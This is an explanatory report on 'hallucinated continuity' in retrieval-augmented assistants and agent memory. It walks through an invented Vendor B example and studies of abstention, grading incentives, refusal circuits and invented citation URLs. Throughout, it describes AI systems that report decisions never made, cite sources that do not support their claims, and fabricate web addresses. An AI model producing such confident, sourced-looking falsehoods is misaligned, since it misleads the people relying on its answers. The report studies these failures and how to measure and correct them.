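# Hallucinated continuity in retrieval-augmented generation: invented citations and decisions that were never made

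## What is hallucinated continuity, and what kind of system produces it?

Hallucinated continuity is a coherent, apparently documented account of the past that fills gaps in the record with invented links, sources or decisions. It is a type of hallucination, which is fluent output from a language model that is false or that the available sources do not support. It arises in systems that give a language model access to a store of text, such as a company archive, the web, or notes from earlier conversations. Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to write an answer. Developers use RAG partly to reduce hallucination. The citations that often come with it let readers check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer look as if it had already been checked.

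In an invented example, an employee asks the company assistant when and why the firm chose Vendor B for billing. The only relevant documents in the archive are the minutes of a 3 March meeting, where the group discussed Vendor B and deferred the decision, and an email with Vendor B's price. The assistant replies that the group approved Vendor B on 3 March because of its price, and cites the minutes.

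The reply is right that the group met on 3 March and discussed Vendor B, that someone sent a price, and that the minutes exist. But it links the meeting to the price with an approval and a motive that appear in neither document. The wording of the question may have contributed to the error, since "when and why" assumes that somebody made a choice. Somebody may have made one later, perhaps in a phone call, without it being recorded in the archive. An accurate reply would have reported the deferral and the price, and added that the archive holds no record of a final decision.

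### From archive to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system converts the firm's files to plain text and splits them into passages, which engineers call chunks. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests passages of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 10 to 15% between neighbours. It also advises keeping headings and timestamps. Where the cut falls can matter a good deal, because in long minutes the case for Vendor B may land in one passage and the line deferring the decision in the next. With passages of 400 tokens, the overlap is only 40 to 60 tokens, so both passages will include that line only if it is close to the cut.

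Next the system indexes the passages, often in two ways. One index matches words and gives rare words more weight. In the classic scheme that van Duijn and colleagues set out, a term's weight is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the term. If an archive has 10,000 passages, of which 20 mention Vendor B and 1,000 mention billing, "Vendor B" counts 2.7 times as much as "billing". The other index matches meaning. Kim et al. (2026) explain in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* that an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space, and that passages close together in that space tend to come up together in a search.

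When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages nearest to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual measure, cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_j q_j p_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

Here *q*ⱼ is the *j*-th number in the question's vector, *p*ⱼ is the *j*-th number in the passage's vector, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores.

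A top-*k* search returns the *k* nearest passages whether or not any of them contains the answer, so a gap in the archive does not produce an empty result. The score is also only a rough measure of closeness in content. Minutes recording Vendor B's approval and minutes recording its deferral share nearly all their vocabulary and subject matter, so they would probably score much alike.

Many systems add further steps. A language model may first rewrite the question, or guess an answer and search for text that resembles the guess. For the Vendor B question, the guess might be "we chose Vendor B because it was cheaper". The search would then start from an invented decision, though the guess serves only as a search key. The system may also retrieve many candidates and then re-rank them with a slower, more accurate model. The sample code in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook fetches 200 candidates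 and passes on the best eight.

The surviving passages go into the context, the text the model is given to work from, along with the instructions, the question and any earlier messages. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* labels each passage with a number, a source and a page. It instructs the model to answer only from these passages, to state openly when they are insufficient, and to cite them by number. In the Vendor B case, the context would hold the minutes as document 1, the email as document 2, and the question.

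The model then writes its answer, drawing on both the context and its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document. The instruction to use only the supplied passages is just more text in the context, and nothing in the basic pipeline enforces it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes the classic design as "retrieve once, then generate", with no way to refine the search if the first batch of evidence is noisy or incomplete. Newer "agentic" versions let the model decide when to search again. An assistant of that kind could have looked for later minutes about Vendor B, found none, and treated their absence as a reason for caution, though it might not have.

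The last part of the pipeline is citation. In the simplest design, the model writes citations as it generates the answer, so the marker for document 1 is generated text like the words before it. Other designs add them afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that finish the answer first and find supporting documents in a separate step. Developers can add a test of whether the cited passage supports the sentence, but the basic pipeline has none. The assistant can therefore cite the real minutes for an approval even though they record that the group deferred the decision. Unless employees follow the citation and read the minutes, they see only a dated, sourced approval.

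### When the system also writes the notes

So far, the assistant can misreport the minutes but cannot change them. *CLAG* (2026), a paper on memory for agents built on small models, describes most standard RAG systems as read-only because they search a static index and treat each question as a separate event. If a second employee asks about Vendor B tomorrow, the system starts again from the same minutes and email.

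Agent memory removes that safeguard. An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, often using tools such as search. Agent memory is a store of notes that the agent writes about past interactions and retrieves later. Mishra and colleagues compare its retrieval to RAG over the agent's own history. The machinery is much the same, with vectors, similarity scores and passages placed in the context, but in agent memory the agent wrote the passages itself.

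Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, reduce the process to three operations. Write *M*ₜ for the contents of the memory at step *t*, and φₜ for the material the agent produces at that step, which may include the output of tools, its reasoning and its partial plans. Then

$$M^{\mathrm{form}}_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(M^{\mathrm{form}}_{t+1}), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)$$

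The first operation, *F*, turns the new material into candidate notes, keeping what seems likely to be useful later and dropping the rest. In a system that remembers conversations, this is the extraction step. The second, *E*, is consolidation, which merges duplicates, settles conflicts between notes and discards those that seem to have little value. The third, *R*, fetches the notes relevant to the current task *Q* and the agent's present observation *o*ₜ.

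The agent's own output can return to it as input because φₜ includes that output. Suppose the company assistant has such a memory and, after answering the employee, stores the note "Vendor B approved 3 March, reason: cost". In the autumn someone asks whether to renew the contract. The note is short and directly on the subject, so it may well outrank a page of minutes in which Vendor B was one item among many. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for errors in memory systems, gives an example of the same kind of error. An assistant tells a user that it remembers the support of the user's friends Linda and Mark. The user replies about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark, the name the assistant had used.

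The line between RAG and agent memory has become hard to draw, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and some systems count as either. Even an ordinary company assistant crosses it by filing its own meeting summaries in the archive it searches, because it is then writing some of its own sources.

### Where the phrase comes from

This report takes the phrase "hallucinated continuity" from *AI and the Collapse of Organisational Memory*, an essay by the British software engineer and technical lead John Kavanagh. It is not an established research term. Kavanagh applies it to companies that index all their documents, put a language model on top, and come to treat the result as the company's memory. They end up with "a neat, searchable story about how the organisation works", which gradually diverges from the real reasons it works that way.

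Kavanagh worries about fabrication, but more about the loss of information. A decision record may show that a team chose one vendor over another, but it often leaves out which alternatives the team only weakly rejected, which constraints were temporary, and whether anyone still believes in the choice. Summaries make this worse because they cut hesitation, side discussion and false starts, where disagreement tends to appear. They also lose the order of events. In Kavanagh's example, a legal department approved a data flow only after engineers had added a safeguard, so a summary that mentions only the approval misrepresents what the lawyers accepted.

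A variant of the Vendor B story shows how hallucinated continuity differs from plain fabrication. In this version, the group did approve Vendor B on 3 March on grounds of cost, but over the finance lead's objections and on condition of a review after six months. The assistant gives the same answer as before. Every word of it is now true and supported by the minutes, but a manager who relies on it will not know about the dispute or the review. Kavanagh would count this as a failure of memory, even though a program that checks citations would pass the answer.

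Kavanagh also draws on psychological research into transactive memory, the knowledge that members of a group have of who knows what. Someone who wants to know about Vendor B might do better to ask the finance lead than to search the archive, but a retrieval system that returns a finished answer gives them little reason to ask. Kavanagh therefore considers an answer that comes too smoothly a more interesting danger than no answer. Kavanagh argues from experience and presents no measurements, so the essay describes the problem well but does not establish how often it occurs. To support the claim that reliance on AI can erode shared knowledge, Kavanagh cites an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, but concedes that it operates at a broader level than a single company.

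Researchers have measured parts of the problem under other names. The usual term for references is *citation hallucination*. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, defines it as a reference that looks plausible but corresponds to no valid scholarly record. For stored notes, Chen and colleagues use the term *memory hallucination*. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes *memorization hallucinations*, in which an agent assumes its memory is accurate without checking it and so acts on outdated, fabricated or conflated notes. Researchers also use *confabulation*, a word from the study of human memory. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya) lists it as one of four classes of memory failure, along with commission, omission and distortion.

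These vocabularies do not match exactly. Chen and colleagues, for instance, count a missing memory as a hallucination, although an omission is a failure to store, retrieve or report something in the record, while a fabrication adds something that isn't there. An omission can still lead to a fabrication. A memory system that keeps "3 March: group discussed Vendor B, price attractive" and drops the deferral has stored nothing false, but it has removed the one fact that contradicted the false answer.

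### Four errors that look alike

Any of four failures can give the employee a wrong answer about Vendor B. Anyone trying to measure or repair the system needs to know which one occurred, because each calls for a different check.

The cited source may not exist. The assistant would have invented a source if it had cited a "procurement resolution of 10 March" that nobody wrote. Wallat and colleagues consider such references relatively easy to spot, and in a company archive, a simple lookup can check for them. The Vendor B answer passes this check because the minutes it cites are real.

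A cited source may exist but not support the claim. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an AI system for small research groups, credits Li and colleagues' CiteTracer framework with separating the question of whether a source supports a claim from whether it exists. The Vendor B answer cites the minutes as evidence of an approval, but they contradict it by recording a deferral. Adding the email as a second citation would not help, because the price it gives is not evidence of why anyone chose Vendor B. Checking that the sources exist will not catch this error, so a person or program has to compare the minutes with the sentence that cites them.

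A source can also support a claim without having helped produce it. Suppose the minutes did record an approval on grounds of cost, and the model's training data included a press release in which Vendor B announced the contract and the reasons for it. The model might answer from its parametric knowledge and then cite the minutes because they seem to match. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They use the term citation faithfulness only when the document both supports the statement and causally contributed to it. A reader can't detect post-rationalization by checking the minutes, because the answer and the citation look the same either way. The actual Vendor B answer is not an example, because the minutes don't support its claim. The model also very probably did use the minutes, if only for the date.

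Finally, the event may never have happened. This is an error about the past, so it would remain even if the assistant had cited nothing. The group did not approve Vendor B on 3 March, because it postponed the decision that day. The firm may still have chosen Vendor B in the unrecorded phone call, perhaps even on grounds of cost, since a missing record does not prove that nothing happened. The answer makes two of the four errors. It cites a real source that does not support the claim, and it reports a decision that nobody made at that meeting.

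Those two errors occurred together here, but they don't have to. If the secretary had typed "approved" by mistake, the minutes would support the assistant's claim, but the claim would still be false. In a paper archive, this requires a human mistake, but in agent memory an earlier wrong answer is enough. Once the assistant has stored its note about the approval of 3 March, a later answer can cite that note. The citation then passes all three tests, because the note exists, supports the claim, and was the text the model used, even though the approval never took place.

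## Why does the model answer when the record does not hold the answer?

The assistant in the Vendor B example could have replied that the archive records no decision. Researchers call this abstention, or declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Language models can abstain, and the standard RAG template even includes an instruction to do so, so it is not obvious why a model would turn two inconclusive documents into a dated approval. One explanation is that the search step supplies documents whether or not they settle the question. Another is that training and grading reward guesses. A third is that signals inside the model that normally suppress an answer sometimes fail. All three could be true, but the evidence for them differs considerably in kind and strength.

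### Relevant documents that do not answer the question

A plain top-*k* search always returns results, but a developer can set a minimum similarity score and discard everything below it. That would exclude the canteen menu but not the minutes of 3 March, because they are about Vendor B.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the problem with the question of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage places the room at CERN. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page, and lists the usual reasons. The second passage is highly relevant, but it does not name a laboratory. A similarity score measures relevance, not whether a passage contains the information the model needs to answer.

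In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question's context as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that context. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The model may combine facts from several passages but may not add links that the passages lack. For example, if the context contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory passages also count as insufficient.

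By this definition, the Vendor B context is insufficient because it gives neither the date of a decision nor a reason for one. If the secretary had typed "approved on grounds of cost" by mistake, the context would have been sufficient, even though the answer would have been false. The definition allows this by design, because a running system has no answer key to check its documents against.

To sort cases in bulk, Joren and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the question and the context but not the correct answer. They told it to list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, including any assumptions hidden in the original question, and to work through them before labelling the context. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases, compared with 81% for a cruder check that looks for the known correct answer in the text. The step about hidden assumptions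 seems well suited to the employee's loaded question about Vendor B.

The rater often found insufficient context even in standard test sets. It rated the context sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages by hand, but for only about 45% in Musique, where each question requires the model to chain two to four facts.

The researchers then compared how often models abstained with and without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is what RAG is meant to achieve, since many of the additional answers were correct. The worrying results came when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer. The table gives these results for the hand-labelled cases, where the labels don't depend on the rater.

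| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Abstained with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

Only 52 of the 115 cases had insufficient context, so a single case changes a percentage for that group by about two points. The models still differed a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the five when the documents held the answer, but among the least reliable when they did not. All five abstained in at least half of the insufficient cases, so missing information made a wrong answer more likely but far from certain.

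None of this proves that the documents themselves caused the wrong answers. The most striking evidence that they did comes from Gemma, a smaller open model. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions with no context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. But the two figures probably cover different sets of questions. In the study's charts, the result without documents covers a whole test set, while the result for insufficient context covers only the questions whose documents were insufficient, and those questions may be harder.

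By contrast, Mistral 7B, another small model, made fewer errors with documents. Its error rate fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Retrieval probably does the most harm when a model would otherwise have declined to answer, and helps somewhat when it would have guessed anyway. If so, retrieval is especially risky for questions about a firm's private affairs. A cautious model has good reason to decline these without documents, but a few pages about Vendor B may lead it to answer even if they don't contain the answer.

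There is also a good argument against abstaining at every gap. On the three public test sets, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They think the models mostly knew those answers from training. Some of the rest were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the documents supplied a missing step in the reasoning. Models are less likely to answer correctly in these ways about a private decision, because their training data is unlikely to mention it. The percentages describe models from 2024, and newer models may abstain more readily.

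### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Insufficient context would do little harm if models reliably abstained from answering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers train and grade models in ways that discourage abstaining. Their argument covers where false statements come from and why they survive later training.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can double as a sorter, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that its errors in writing are then at least

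$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that contains an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share of statements the model would wrongly sort as valid or invalid. *V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is tiny. Pretraining tends to keep δ small as well. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for birthdays because they follow no pattern. A model can't infer a missing birthday from other people's birthdays the way it can learn spelling rules from examples.

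A companion result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem assumes arbitrary facts with a single correct answer. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that books and articles usually get many mentions. By this logic models should rarely invent references, yet they are well known for doing so. The paper suggests that neural networks may just be a poor way to store such details.

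After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove these errors. The second part of the argument concerns the tests by which they judge the result. Suppose a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore wins whenever *p* is above zero, however small it is. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold chosen by the examiner. The expected score for answering becomes

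$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula). If a model is 60% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

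Retrieval changes *p* but not the rule. If the minutes and the email make "3 March, because of the price" 30% likely to match the answer key, guessing it earns 0.3 points on average on a right-or-nothing test, while "the archive records no decision" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucination, but this kind of grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may well score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

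In the 2026 study, models were tested on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions without supplied documents. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of them, got 20.6% right and got 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction telling GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count and that it should never abstain, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. It answered about 62 more questions out of every hundred, getting roughly six right and 56 wrong. So it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

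The same study tested four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the instructions set a threshold of 0.75, all four did worse than a model that abstained on every question would have. They abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. These tests ran in February 2026, more than a year after the Google study, and suggest that overconfidence persisted. However, they didn't test RAG, and a model that guesses at obscure trivia might guess less when given a page of minutes.

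In another experiment in the study, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models. But it also reduced the share of correct answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have rejected the change.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that scoreboards shape how models behave. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the first paper, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Any influence has to come through developers, who choose data, methods and models with the scores in mind. Neither paper trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results, which would test the claim directly. Changing the instructions shows that a model can adjust how often it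 abstains, but not how it acquired its usual habits. GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate is also a difficulty for the strong version of the argument, because OpenAI produced that model while the old scoreboards were still in use.

Human ratings add to the pressure from benchmarks. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, often through a reward model, which is a second model that learns to predict those ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. That could matter for the Vendor B question, where agreeing with the employee means accepting that somebody made a choice. If ratings are a large part of the cause, new benchmark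 rules would fix only part of the problem.

Some researchers hold that no change of incentives could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The two groups disagree largely because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, which would seem to include "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. The narrower definition is more useful for an archive assistant, because an employee who is told that there is no record can ask someone.

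Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, that sorting every reply into right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. The accurate reply about Vendor B doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because it answers part of the question and admits ignorance about the rest.

### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Incentives explain why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but not what happens inside the model on a particular question. Models do carry some information about how likely they are to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated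 after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal activity of models, suggests one way such information can mislead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled questions about people, using "features", patterns of activity that respond to particular concepts. Features that promote a refusal to answer were active by default when a user asked a question. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activated features associated with known entities, which suppressed the refusal features, so the model answered. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, the refusal features stayed active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

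This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact in question is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. They suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a suitable paper.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues identified internal directions in Google's small Gemma 2 models that distinguish known from unknown films, songs, cities and sports players. Strengthening the "known" direction made the chat version of the model invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss, while strengthening the "unknown" direction made it refuse questions about familiar things.

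In both studies the researchers altered the signal and the behaviour changed, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation. But the models were small or are now old, and the questions concerned single names with no retrieved documents, so applying the result to RAG takes some guesswork. "Vendor B" appears in the question, the minutes and the email, and that repetition might have much the same effect as a name familiar from training. Joren and colleagues similarly suggest that abstention fell in their study because any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, but they measured only the answers, so this remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by recording the same internal features while a model answers one question with no passage, with an irrelevant passage, and with a relevant passage that lacks the answer.

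## How can a system that searches cite sources that do not exist?

The company assistant was wrong about the meeting of 3 March, but the minutes it cited do exist. How the system produces its citations largely determines whether it could also have cited a document that nobody wrote, such as a "procurement resolution of 10 March".

In a closed design, the model can cite only the numbered passages in its context. It writes a number, and ordinary software replaces it with the title and link stored with that passage. The Vendor B context holds two documents, so the only valid numbers are 1 and 2. If the model writes 3, the software finds no match and can delete the marker or request a new answer. The model may still pick the wrong passage, but it can't invent a title or link because it never writes one.

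In an open design, the model writes the title or web address token by token, like the rest of its answer. Web addresses follow patterns that a model can learn. A newspaper's addresses often contain the section, the date and a few words of the headline, so a model that has seen thousands of them can write a convincing one for an article the newspaper never published.

References to papers follow an equally regular pattern. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces some suspicious references from published conference papers. One gives a preprint number ending in 12345, which belongs to a different paper. Another credits three researchers with an article that does not exist. It lists a real journal, a volume and page numbers, but its link leads to a real paper on another subject.

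Models that write references without searching often invent them. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate rose from 28% for publications from 2000 to 99% for those from 2025, which the models had probably seen little of in training.

Searching should help because it gives the model real web addresses to cite. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, point out that some early systems could not invent addresses. The original RAG system searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and OpenAI's WebGPT collected its references from pages it had opened. Commercial products may not limit citations in this way. A model can have ten search results in its context and still write an address from what it learned in training. Rao and colleagues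 also suspect that models sometimes combine parts of several retrieved addresses into a new one that leads nowhere, though they could not inspect the products to check.

### Invented addresses and dead ones

A link can fail because a real page has moved or its website has closed. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. They call an address stale if it once worked, and hallucinated if it probably never did. Readers get an error either way, but a stale address suggests that the search tool's index is out of date, while a hallucinated one suggests that the model made something up.

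To separate them, the researchers first sent each address a browser-style request. They counted the address as not resolving if the connection failed, the request timed out or the server returned an error code other than 403 ("forbidden"), which many publishers return to any automated visitor. They then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. They classed an address as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none.

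They applied the test to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using answers that other researchers had collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight were ordinary models with a search tool, and two were "deep research" agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long report.

| System | Addresses | Not resolving | Invented | Stale |
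|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1, search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
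| GPT-4o mini, search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 3% and 13% of the addresses counted as invented under this test, and between 5% and 18% did not resolve. Rao and colleagues report 53,090 addresses for DRBench, but the counts for these ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the collection. The researchers left out the other 13 for reasons such as missing text or too few links. For three of those, every address counted as invented, which the researchers took as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web.

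None of the roughly 110 dead links from the four OpenAI search models appeared in the archive, so none were stale. If the models had been copying from a real search index, a few of those links should have been old pages that had since gone offline. Rao and colleagues read the lack of stale links as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without drawing on their search results. That seems the most likely explanation, but the samples are small and only OpenAI could confirm it.

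### Do agents that search more invent more?

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many steps of searching and summarizing.

The pooled figure is misleading, though, because Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses and had by far the worst rate. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. Gemini's agent invented addresses almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent invented them less often than any of the four OpenAI search models. Two agents are too few to show that long research makes invention more likely. The gap between them fits the contrast between open and closed designs better. Rao and colleagues speculate that OpenAI's agent may have been restricted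 to addresses it had actually visited, which would make it nearly a closed design.

The number of invented addresses in a report also depends on how many it cites. Gemini's agent cited about 113 addresses per report, so a typical report contained around 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent cited about 41 per report, of which one or two were invented.

The second part of the study covered 168,021 addresses from three newer models answering ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share that did not resolve was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the three models it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude it reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures aren't comparable with the 3–13%, because they include stale addresses as well as invented ones. The researchers also took the addresses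 from the parts of each reply that record the search tool's activity, so the figures may reflect dead pages in search indexes more than invention by the model.

### How far to trust the 3–13%

Rao and colleagues' test counts a real page's address as invented if the page has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never saved it. Their description of their rates of invention as conservative lower bounds is therefore too strong. They acknowledge this source of error in a footnote but think errors in the other direction outweigh it.

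Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, used a similar test and found supposedly invented addresses even among those the search engine had returned. A search engine should rarely list a page that never existed, so at least some of these were probably real pages that the archive had missed.

Other errors make the rates too low. An invented address can lead by chance to a working page, as with the nonexistent journal article whose link opens a different paper. The decision to set aside code 403 could also hide a fair number of invented addresses. Rao and colleagues defend it with an audit. They opened 383 such addresses from the ExpertQA answers in a real browser and found 99.7% "not dead", but only 16% showed an actual page. The other 84% stopped at a paywall or a barrier against bots, which proves that the publisher's site is running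 but not that the article exists. Such a barrier may well give the same response to an address that the model made up.

The 3–13% is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum, because some errors raise it, others lower it, and nobody has measured their size.

### Newer chatbots in everyday use

The systems in the DRBench comparison date from 2024 and 2025. Amani and colleagues provide more recent figures, from September 2026. They recruited 613 people who used their legal right to request their own data from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek and then donated it. The donated data contained 171,264 real conversations with records of searches, results and citations. The researchers also sent 1,000 of the donated questions to four models released between February and May 2026, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3.

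In both settings, only 1–2% of cited addresses were invented. The records also let the researchers check whether a cited address had appeared in the search results, which Rao and colleagues could only infer. About 5% of the 168,510 addresses that ChatGPT cited in the donated conversations had not appeared in the results. In the controlled test, all 6,790 addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited had appeared there.

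ChatGPT seems to have moved towards the closed design over time. The share of its citations that came from search results was 93% with GPT-4o, 98.5% with GPT-5 and 99.9% with GPT-5.2, but only 92% with the smaller GPT-5 mini. An address from outside the results isn't necessarily false, since a model may have memorised the home page of a well-known organisation.

The rates of 3–13% and the later 1–2% are not directly comparable because the studies defined invented addresses differently. Amani and colleagues counted an address as invented only if the server returned one of two codes for a nonexistent page, whereas Rao and colleagues included nearly every kind of failure. The questions differed too. People ask chatbots about travel and health, and most of those answers need a handful of popular websites rather than a hundred specialised sources. Newer models have probably improved, but showing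 this would require using the same questions and test.

### Letting the model check its own links

An invented web address is one of the easier errors to catch, because a program can try the link before the reader does. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program, urlhealth, that labels an address as live, dead (the page is gone but the archive has a copy), likely hallucinated (the page is missing and the archive has no copy) or unknown.

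They gave the tool to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search, check their links and replace bad ones while writing an answer. Gemini's interface did not allow both tools at once, so it wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate step. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

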